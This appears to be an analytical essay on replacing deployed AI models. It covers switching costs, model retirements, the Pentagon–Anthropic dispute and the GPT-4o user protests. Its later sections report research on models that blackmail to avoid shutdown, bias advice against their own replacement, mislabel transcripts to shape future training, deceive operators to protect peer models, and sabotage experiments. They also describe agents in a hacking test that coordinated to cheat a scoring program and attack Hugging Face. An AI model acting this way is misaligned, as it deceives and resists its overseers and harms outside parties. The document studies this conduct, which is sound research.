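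Most of what the agent has learned about the job is therefore in its stored memory, the notes it saves in one session and reads in later ones. One note might record that a certain garage inflates its bills. If no employee reads the notes, they are private knowledge, like a county clerk's. But the company can copy the notes, while a magistrate could not copy a clerk's memory. The exception is when the notes are on the provider's computers in a form the company cannot export.

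Logs can make replacement easier. The company can run last year's claims through a new model and compare its decisions with the old ones.

An agent's instructions get longer because staff add a line whenever it makes a mistake. Many of these lines correct the tendencies of one model, and its successor may have different ones.

Connections and permissions, such as access to the payment system, are the closest thing the agent has to a governor's treasury, since it can spend money through them. But the company can withdraw them quickly and give them to a successor once its security staff approve. The agent may also have written code that the company relies on and that no employee fully understands.

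When an AI system settles an insurance company's claims, the employees who used to do it forget how, and new ones never learn. The staff may know less about the work every year, unlike the clerks in a Qing county, who stayed in place and knew more than the magistrate. This makes it harder to give the work back to employees. Their loss of skill matters less if another model takes over, but somebody still has to judge whether that model settles claims correctly.

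### Who gains from switching costs?

A switching cost is the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing one system with another. If switching would cost the insurer $500,000, the provider can overcharge it by almost that much in total before the insurer has a reason to leave. The agent gets none of this money. It could gain from the insurer's dependence only if it had some way to exploit it, for example by omitting information from its notes that a successor would need.

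Providers also decide how long a model stays available. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that customers' programs would lose access to GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its term was about sixteen months, slightly shorter than that of an eighteenth-century kadi. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, OpenAI later said it was retiring that model to free computing capacity for newer ones, although some users were attached to it.

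A forced retirement can be expensive. Suppose the insurer sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens (word fragments) a month and gets 100 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists, this costs $450 a month. GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, would cost $1,500 for the same work, and GPT-6 Luna would cost $150. The insurer can save money by choosing Luna, but only if it can test whether Luna is good enough.

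Model retirements also keep clients from delaying a change while it gets harder, which is the mistake the short-sighted ruler made in the earlier made-up example. A client that must change models every sixteen months has to keep its instructions and tests in working order. But the easiest change is usually to the same provider's next model, so the client may replace models often without getting any practice at leaving the provider.

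### Giving one model's instructions to another

Some failures appear at once. GPT-5 let programs ask for "minimal" reasoning, but Terra and Luna have no such setting, so clients must change any program that uses that setting. Other changes are easier to miss because programs keep working. From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, and TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) warns that the programs' answers, speed and cost will change.

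In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of the examples and questions they gave to several models. For one model, accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between formats. How well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another. These models were much weaker than today's, and 76 points was the most extreme gap, so a client changing models now should expect a smaller loss of accuracy.

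*PromptBridge* (2025) found that instructions written for one model often did substantially worse on a second model than instructions optimised for the second.

A client may never notice such a loss. Suppose the insurer's old model settled 85 percent of test claims correctly. The new one settles 88 percent with the old instructions and could settle 93 percent with instructions written for it. The insurer sees an improvement of three percentage points and doesn't know that it has missed another five. If it compares several new models using the old instructions, it may also reject the best one.

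### The US Defense Department and Claude

The US Defense Department had to remove an AI model that it was using in wartime. It began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported a year later that Anthropic was the only AI company on the department's classified networks. Two sources told CBS News that the military had used Claude in its strikes on Iran.

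The dispute was about what the military could do with the model. In September 2025 the department insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department replied that the law already prohibited such surveillance and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons. It did not want a supplier to set its own limits.

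| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic products within 180 days |
| June | The department is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems |
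| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic under one procurement law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion of Claude under another law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |

The dates of the orders come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports the June tests.

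The 180 days ended on 2 September. The next day, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban after the commerce secretary's comments had cast doubt on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives the final deadline as 30 September, so the department seems to have allowed itself about four more weeks. After the appeals ruling, a spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

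The department had announced in March that the designation took effect immediately, yet it gave itself half a year to comply. Presumably it could not remove the supposed danger to its operations at once. It is unclear from the delay how much of the work was technical, since the department had to test other models for classified systems and was also fighting Anthropic in two courts.

Lockheed Martin, a Pentagon contractor, expected "minimal impacts" from Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk because the company did not rely on a single provider of language models for any part of its work, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026).

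The court record contains little about anything Claude had accumulated in its post. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the appeals court: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

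The majority accepted that Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. The objection was thus to the training Claude brought with it, as a Qing official brought his native-place ties. Rotating copies would not have helped, because every copy has the same training, so the department had to exclude the whole model family.

Claude was hard to remove because it was the only model on the classified networks. The department had created that situation itself by admitting only one company. This gave Anthropic some leverage in the dispute, but not enough to keep Claude in place.

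The two court rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts applied different laws. The California judge applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and found no hostile motive. The appeals court applied a law that covers "any person", and decided that motive did not matter. The California judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, while the appeals court rejected the company's retaliation claim. In mid-October the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the department could still exclude Claude.

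### OpenAI and Cursor

In the Cursor case, the provider wanted to leave. Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among models from several companies. On 14 August 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November.

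OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated those terms by using the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. It decided not to supply Cursor with future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

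Cursor could have managed without OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

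Truell had a reason to make the loss sound small, and share of traffic is an imperfect measure of dependence. A developer who used an OpenAI model for one difficult task a week would add little to the figure, but might have found that model the hardest to replace.

Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff by opening their own OpenAI accounts or going through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. But Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that some of Cursor's most convenient features worked only with models supplied through Cursor.

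OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

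Because Cursor never lost the models, the case doesn't show how much harm removing them would have done. OpenAI did get better terms after threatening to withdraw them, though the threat may not have been the reason. The models themselves played no part in the dispute. The companies' reasons for settling also had little to do with any single deployment, since OpenAI wanted to reach developers and Cursor wanted to offer them a choice.

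### Rules and contracts against lock-in

Governments have begun to treat dependence on a single provider, or lock-in, as a problem. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It requires agencies to write contracts that protect them against lock-in, for example with terms on moving data and models, passing knowledge to a successor, and clear pricing.

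The memorandum binds agencies, not providers, so a provider has to hand over only what its contract specifies. It also exempts national security systems, so it did not cover the classified networks where the Defense Department depended on one company.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to switch providers. These services probably include most AI models that a provider runs for its clients. A customer has to give at most two months' notice, and the provider must then normally complete the transfer within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

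The insurer could use these rules to recover its claims data and probably the agent's notes. It could not demand the model's weights, because the rules exempt a provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. The rules also don't require the next model to perform as well with the same notes and instructions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that they do not protect a customer whose provider leaves, which was Cursor's position.

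Clients can protect themselves further by keeping the agent's memory on their own computers as plain text, which any model can read. Many systems also convert the notes into long lists of numbers to search them by meaning. A different model may need different numbers, but the client can generate them from the saved text. Portable memory is less useful if the notes are wrong or assume tools the next agent lacks.

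A contract with a second provider helps most if the client uses that provider. Cursor and Lockheed Martin could expect small losses because they already worked with several models. An unused provider may turn out to lack the necessary security approval, and nobody will have written instructions for its model. Keeping two systems ready means testing both and paying for some work twice. For a small firm, this may cost more than an occasional difficult switch.

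A client can also run an open model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own machines. No provider can then retire it or change its price. But the client has to maintain the machines, and the model may be less capable than the best ones on the market.

### Who carries out the replacement?

To replace an AI system, someone has to list its connections, rewrite its instructions, and choose the tests the new model must pass. The client's own engineers, a consulting firm or the new provider may do this work. Whoever does it learns how the deployment works and influences which model gets the post. Stalin built up his power in the office that assigned Soviet party officials to their jobs, and a firm that handles every replacement for a client could gain a similar but smaller advantage.

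The Defense Department could order its own offices to stop using Claude, but its contractors had also built Claude into their work. According to Mondaq, the department asked them to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. A contractor knows its own software better than the department does, so the department had to rely on reports from the people it was checking, much as the Qing court did.

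Developers who used Cursor had a similar problem. Cursor made it easy to change models, so they depended less on any one provider but came to depend on Cursor. When SpaceX bought Cursor, the company offering them a choice of models also owned one of those models. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports a promise that Grok Build will keep supporting other companies' models. But developers don't control how prominently it displays them or what it charges.

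Providers can influence the choice of a successor too. OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model it retires, and Google, through its rerouting, chooses one for any client that does nothing. TecAdmin also reports that OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the date for retiring its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, along with its Agent Builder and a service for storing instructions. A client that kept its only tests there would have had to move them before using them to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's.

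The insurer can reduce this dependence by keeping its own tests and list of connections, and by not letting the firm that installs a new model also decide whether it works. But it still needs employees who can tell whether a claim was settled correctly. If they have all forgotten how, it will have to pay another firm to judge the new model, with no good way to check that firm's verdict.

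## Do AI systems gain followings or resist replacement?

People who talk to a chatbot every day usually know which model they are using, and some have protested publicly when it was retired, whereas an insurer's customers rarely know which model settled their claims. Whether a model will itself act to avoid replacement is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from staged tests.

### GPT-4o's two removals

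OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. It stayed the default for 451 days, which Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* was the longest run of any default model except the original. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and withdrew GPT-4o from most users.

Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes how, within hours of GPT-4o's replacement, thousands of users were posting petitions, testimonials and complaints, many with the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said some subscribers had needed more time to move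 their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

The dispute continued while GPT-4o was back in service. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in a public post and hoped it would die soon.

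On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That would be 100,000 people for every hundred million daily users. If OpenAI counted all its users, the figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only subscribers could choose it.

This time OpenAI kept to its date. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that other companies' programs could still use GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the version that had matched the one in ChatGPT.

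The second protest may have failed because OpenAI had spent six months giving users fewer reasons to want GPT-4o. It made its newer models warmer and let users adjust their tone. It also gave two weeks' notice instead of none. Any of these changes might have reduced the number of people willing to protest, and OpenAI may have decided that it was willing to lose the rest.

### Who the protesters were

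Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described relying on it for work, and 6 percent did both. Lai argues that taking away users' choice of model turned private grievances into collective protest, though the posts show only that complaints about lost choice and demands for rights tended to appear together.

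These posts came from just 381 accounts. Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 originals from between August 2025 and March 2026, and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Many posters asked for GPT-4o back and also said how they thought a company should retire a model. But people who use a protest hashtag are mostly protesters, so neither study shows how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

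The attachment extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and compared the old model to "a friend of my heart". The attachment also doesn't seem to have depended on GPT-4o being kinder than its successors. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that the newer models were cold and concluded that they differed from GPT-4o in something other than empathy.

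The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The model would not need to plan this. A company trains its model to give answers that people like, and the people who like those answers most then defend the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

Dependence seems to affect a minority of users. In the *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 22 participants, or 14.8 percent, reported at least one of five symptoms of dependence on AI at the end of the study. The average participant disagreed that they had any of the five. Participants who used the system for emotional and social purposes found it more humanlike over the weeks.

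### How fast can a model gain influence?

A governor needed months or years to win over a district. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems could change people's minds in a single conversation, typically 14 minutes long.

Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

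The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words a message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Persuasiveness also depended more on how many factual claims a speaker made than on how many were accurate.

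AI was better at raising money too. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

But most of this influence faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A chatbot that someone uses every day could renew its influence, whereas these participants had talked to a stranger only once. The researchers also assigned the positions to argue for, so the experiments show how well AI can persuade, but not whether a model would use that ability to keep its post.

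### When a model learns that it will be replaced

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes acted against their operators in fictional workplace scenarios. In the best-known result, some models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes pre-release tests in which Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. It argued hardest when its replacement would not share its values.

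Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. It found that one remedy, training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas, brought the rate to zero. This was surprising because the training involved only conversation, while the test required the model to act on its own.

A more ordinary danger is that a model gives biased advice about its own replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for this. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace its AI system with one that scores slightly better. Each model answered every scenario twice, first as the system in use and then as the proposed replacement.

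Suppose the old system scores 80 and the new one 82. Because switching takes some trouble, a model could reasonably recommend either one. But if it recommends keeping the old system when told it is the old system, and switching when told it is the new one, its recommendation depends on which system it was told it is. The researchers counted how often this happened, and the table gives some of the results.

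| Model | Scenarios in which it favoured itself both times |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40 percent. The bias did not always decline as models improved. GPT-5.2 was more capable than GPT-5.1 but three times as biased.

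As a control, the researchers asked models to judge the same pairs from an outsider's position. When the new system was only slightly better, the outsiders often preferred to keep the old one, presumably because switching has costs. As the gap widened, they chose the new system. In the most biased models, the outsider generally agreed with the proposed replacement, so the bias came mainly from the system in use resisting its removal. That system often cited risks and costs that were not in the scenario.

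The researchers tested six models on a version where the old system was a known security risk, and all six still showed the bias, at rates from 31 to 78 percent. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one reduced the bias. When the researchers used real products and their published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent.

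Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores. Its 3.5 percent may therefore reflect a tendency to give way more than good judgement, which would make its advice on choosing a successor of little use.

### Protecting successors and other models

A governor who could not keep his post might still try to choose his successor. AI models have some opportunity to do this because companies have them grade the conversations used to train later models.

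Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. In all 18 transcripts, a Claude model had refused a request on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always that it had not complied. With no stated consequence, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 27.8 percent of the time. The figure rose to 85.6 percent when the researchers said the correct answer would be used to train future models out of such refusals, and fell to 16.7 percent when they said it would protect the refusals.

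Four models from other companies gave wrong answers in 1 to 14 percent of cases under the first condition. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because they picked transcripts about matters on which Claude models tend to have strong views. Stricter grading rules and letting the judge decline to answer each greatly reduced the errors. Even when it could decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer about a quarter of the time under the looser rules.

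The Claude models were protecting a kind of behaviour, not themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested something closer to self-preservation by giving models influence over how their successor was built. When a model's idea of itself could also apply to the successor, the model made the successor a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instructions. The base models used for comparison did this 4 percent of the time.

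Models have also protected other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models on tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown. They had no instructions to protect that model, and the only information they had about it was how it had behaved towards them in the past. All eight still sometimes deceived the operator or interfered with the shutdown. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative, in up to 99 percent of cases.

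*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) identifies the researchers as a team from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating human loyalty, avoiding harm to others, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". Soviet officials in a family circle protected colleagues who could protect them in return, but these models had no obvious reason to expect a favour in return. A general reluctance to cause harm is therefore a simpler explanation than an alliance.

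### Are the tests realistic?

Researchers designed many of these scenarios to make models misbehave. Lynch and colleagues, who used only simulations, say they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models. A search like this can show that a failure is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work.

Migliarini and colleagues' test is less open to this objection because it uses a thousand versions of a routine business question. But the model only gives advice, which a manager can ignore.

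Another objection is that the models are role-playing. A model told that it is about to be shut down may continue the story as a science-fiction writer would. Anthropic partly agrees. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that the company traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the idea that such text matters. Researchers trained a model on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving, then tested it in new situations. In one, it was a university help-desk assistant during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it running. It cited the troubleshooting knowledge it had built up, an argument a county clerk might have made to a new magistrate.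 It did not refuse the task or lie.

Role-play could also explain much of the bias that Migliarini and colleagues found. A model may argue for whichever system it has been told it is, as a lawyer argues for a client. The outsider control cannot rule this out, because the outsider had no role to play. But one model still favoured itself in 32 percent of scenarios after the researchers explicitly told it to accept replacement. Even if a model is only playing a role, a company that follows its biased advice keeps the worse system.

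Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Migliarini and colleagues told a reasoning model that it was in an evaluation, its bias fell from 33 to 20 percent, though the bias of a version without reasoning hardly changed. Some tests may therefore understate the problem. Others could overstate it, if a model treats an obvious test as a game.

Lynch and colleagues had some evidence from a scenario in which a model had to run an experiment it disagreed with. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs it wrote that it might be in a test, and it sabotaged seven of those and four of the other eight. There were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made any difference, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

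The same doubt applies to the perfect blackmail scores of recent Claude models, which also measure only one kind of failure. The Claude models that gave wrong labels to protect future models' behaviour were all newer than Haiku 4.5.

### What Anthropic promises retired models

In November 2025, partly in response to the resistance it had seen in tests, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on them.

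The reasoning resembles the case for giving a displaced official another post or a comfortable retirement. A model whose weights are preserved is out of service but could in principle be brought back.

Claude Sonnet 3.6 was the first model to go through a trial interview. It was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to help users who had become attached to particular models, and the company did both.

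Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it. The model had expressed a wish to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review and post the essays and can veto them. Anthropic has not promised the same to other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises with each one. Its *Model deprecations* page shows that other models typically get about two months' notice. On 30 September 2026, for example, the company announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November.

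The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments for going beyond anything at other AI companies, but wanted more practical ways to keep old models accessible. Neither of Anthropic's announcements reports a test of whether the promises make models less likely to resist replacement. The closest evidence is Migliarini and colleagues' finding that models objected less to a successor described as a version of themselves.

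Keeping Opus 3 available and publishing its essays comforts users who are attached to it, but may also help it keep its following.

### Followers without force

In 1603 the garrison at Kanizsa petitioned for its old commander, and the Ottoman government sent him back. In August 2025, GPT-4o's users asked OpenAI to bring back the model, and the company restored it. Both petitions succeeded because the Ottoman government needed loyal soldiers on the frontier and OpenAI needed subscribers.

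The soldiers had weapons, whereas OpenAI's users could only cancel their subscriptions, embarrass the company or move to a competitor if it refused. That was enough to win a six-month delay, at a time when restoring the model was fairly easy. It could not prevent the retirement, because OpenAI held the weights and nobody else could run GPT-4o without its consent.

A governor could also reward his supporters with jobs and lenient verdicts, and call on them when he needed them. GPT-4o could offer its defenders only more conversation, which they would have received whether or not they protested. This bond was weaker than a patron-client tie, and OpenAI could try to transfer it to the next model by making that model friendlier. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies that build persuasive systems may gain the most influence from them, because the companies decide what the models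 argue for.

An open model would give its followers more power, because they could keep it running themselves with neither weapons nor the developer's permission.

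## Does replacing an AI model remove what it left behind?

An official can be in only one district at a time, but a provider can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If an insurer uses one copy for car claims and another for house claims, swapping them changes nothing, because both have the same weights and each reads the notes stored in its new post. An Ottoman governor took his memories and his retinue with him when he moved, whereas a copy takes nothing, and its notes stay in the post for the next copy to read.

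Unlike an official, a copy can also lose its memory completely if the insurer deletes its notes and starts a new session. But deleting the notes doesn't affect the code the copy wrote, the records it changed or the messages it sent to other systems.

### Ties that formed in hours

Rotation works best when an official needs time to gather followers. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began to cooperate within hours of finding one another.

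OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym, and it meant to keep the agents apart. Some of them found they could leave messages in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

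Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but believed that a scoring program would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

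METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scoring program and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and one that refused to take part.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent became an important coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer.

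Within days, the group had something like all four components of a local power base. The coordinator had followers, the board held knowledge that OpenAI's staff lacked, and the agents had stolen passwords and the use of an outside computer. They also had a form of succession. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent called it "my predecessor" and became the coordinator.

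But these agents were trying to pass a test, not to keep a post. They also interfered with each other's work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program. On 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board fell sharply. METR does not know why they stopped.

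About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because similar models were working on similar tasks. If so, their ties resembled those between Chinese officials from the same province, who had something in common before they met. The ties may also have come from training, since one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in some situations. Shorter sessions would do little to weaken either kind of tie.

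The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave like this. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and METR studied the records of those that did.

### Models that judge their relatives

METR had about 1,300 records, many millions of words long, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When they asked a second copy to review the case, it suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but could not rule it out.

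An AI version of the Chinese ban on serving alongside relatives or examiners would stop a model from judging copies of itself, other models from its provider, and models trained on its answers. It would affect a lot of current practice, because companies often use one model to grade another.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favour models trained on their own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 questions, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. They compared the trained models in pairs, with the original three models choosing the better answers.

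The score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. Suppose two students are equally good, and each wins 60 percent of the time when its own teacher judges and 40 percent when the other does. Each averages 50 percent, and 60 is 20 percent higher than 50, so the score is 20 percent.

When GPT-4o and Gemini judged their students, the bias score was 23.6 percent for one small model and 27.9 percent for another. The pair of Llama and Gemini also favoured their own students, but the pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias. Both pairs with a clear bias included Gemini, so different judges might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

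The bias also depended on how closely the judge was related to the student's teacher:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same provider, different series | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the bias persisted through an extra generation. The judge's answers trained one small model, whose answers trained another, and the judge still favoured the second. But the bias disappeared when a model was only given four of the teacher's answers as examples in its instructions. This suggests that giving a successor a few examples from the old model doesn't make the old model favour it.

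The judges seemed to help their students unknowingly. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as chance. But a simple classifier could tell which student had written an answer 82 percent of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style, a remedy similar to the recopying of Chinese examination papers, cut the bias between GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5 to 9 percent.

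There is less evidence here on how much judges favour their own answers. Li and colleagues compared a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 with one based on people's votes. GPT-4 ranked itself one place higher than people ranked it, and ranked three related models an average of 1.33 places higher. With only four models, these differences could be due to chance. The judges in the main experiment all date from 2024, and newer ones may be more or less biased.

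### Do models from different providers make the same mistakes?

A judge from another provider has less reason to favour a model's style, but it may still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so about 60 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more choices per question, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

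Suppose the insurer's model gets 100 claims wrong, and a second model that checks its work gets 50 of the same claims wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those 50 claims, the checker approves 30 of the mistakes. If they gave the same wrong answer on a third of them, it would approve about 17. A model from a second provider is still a useful check, but a weaker one than the insurer might expect.

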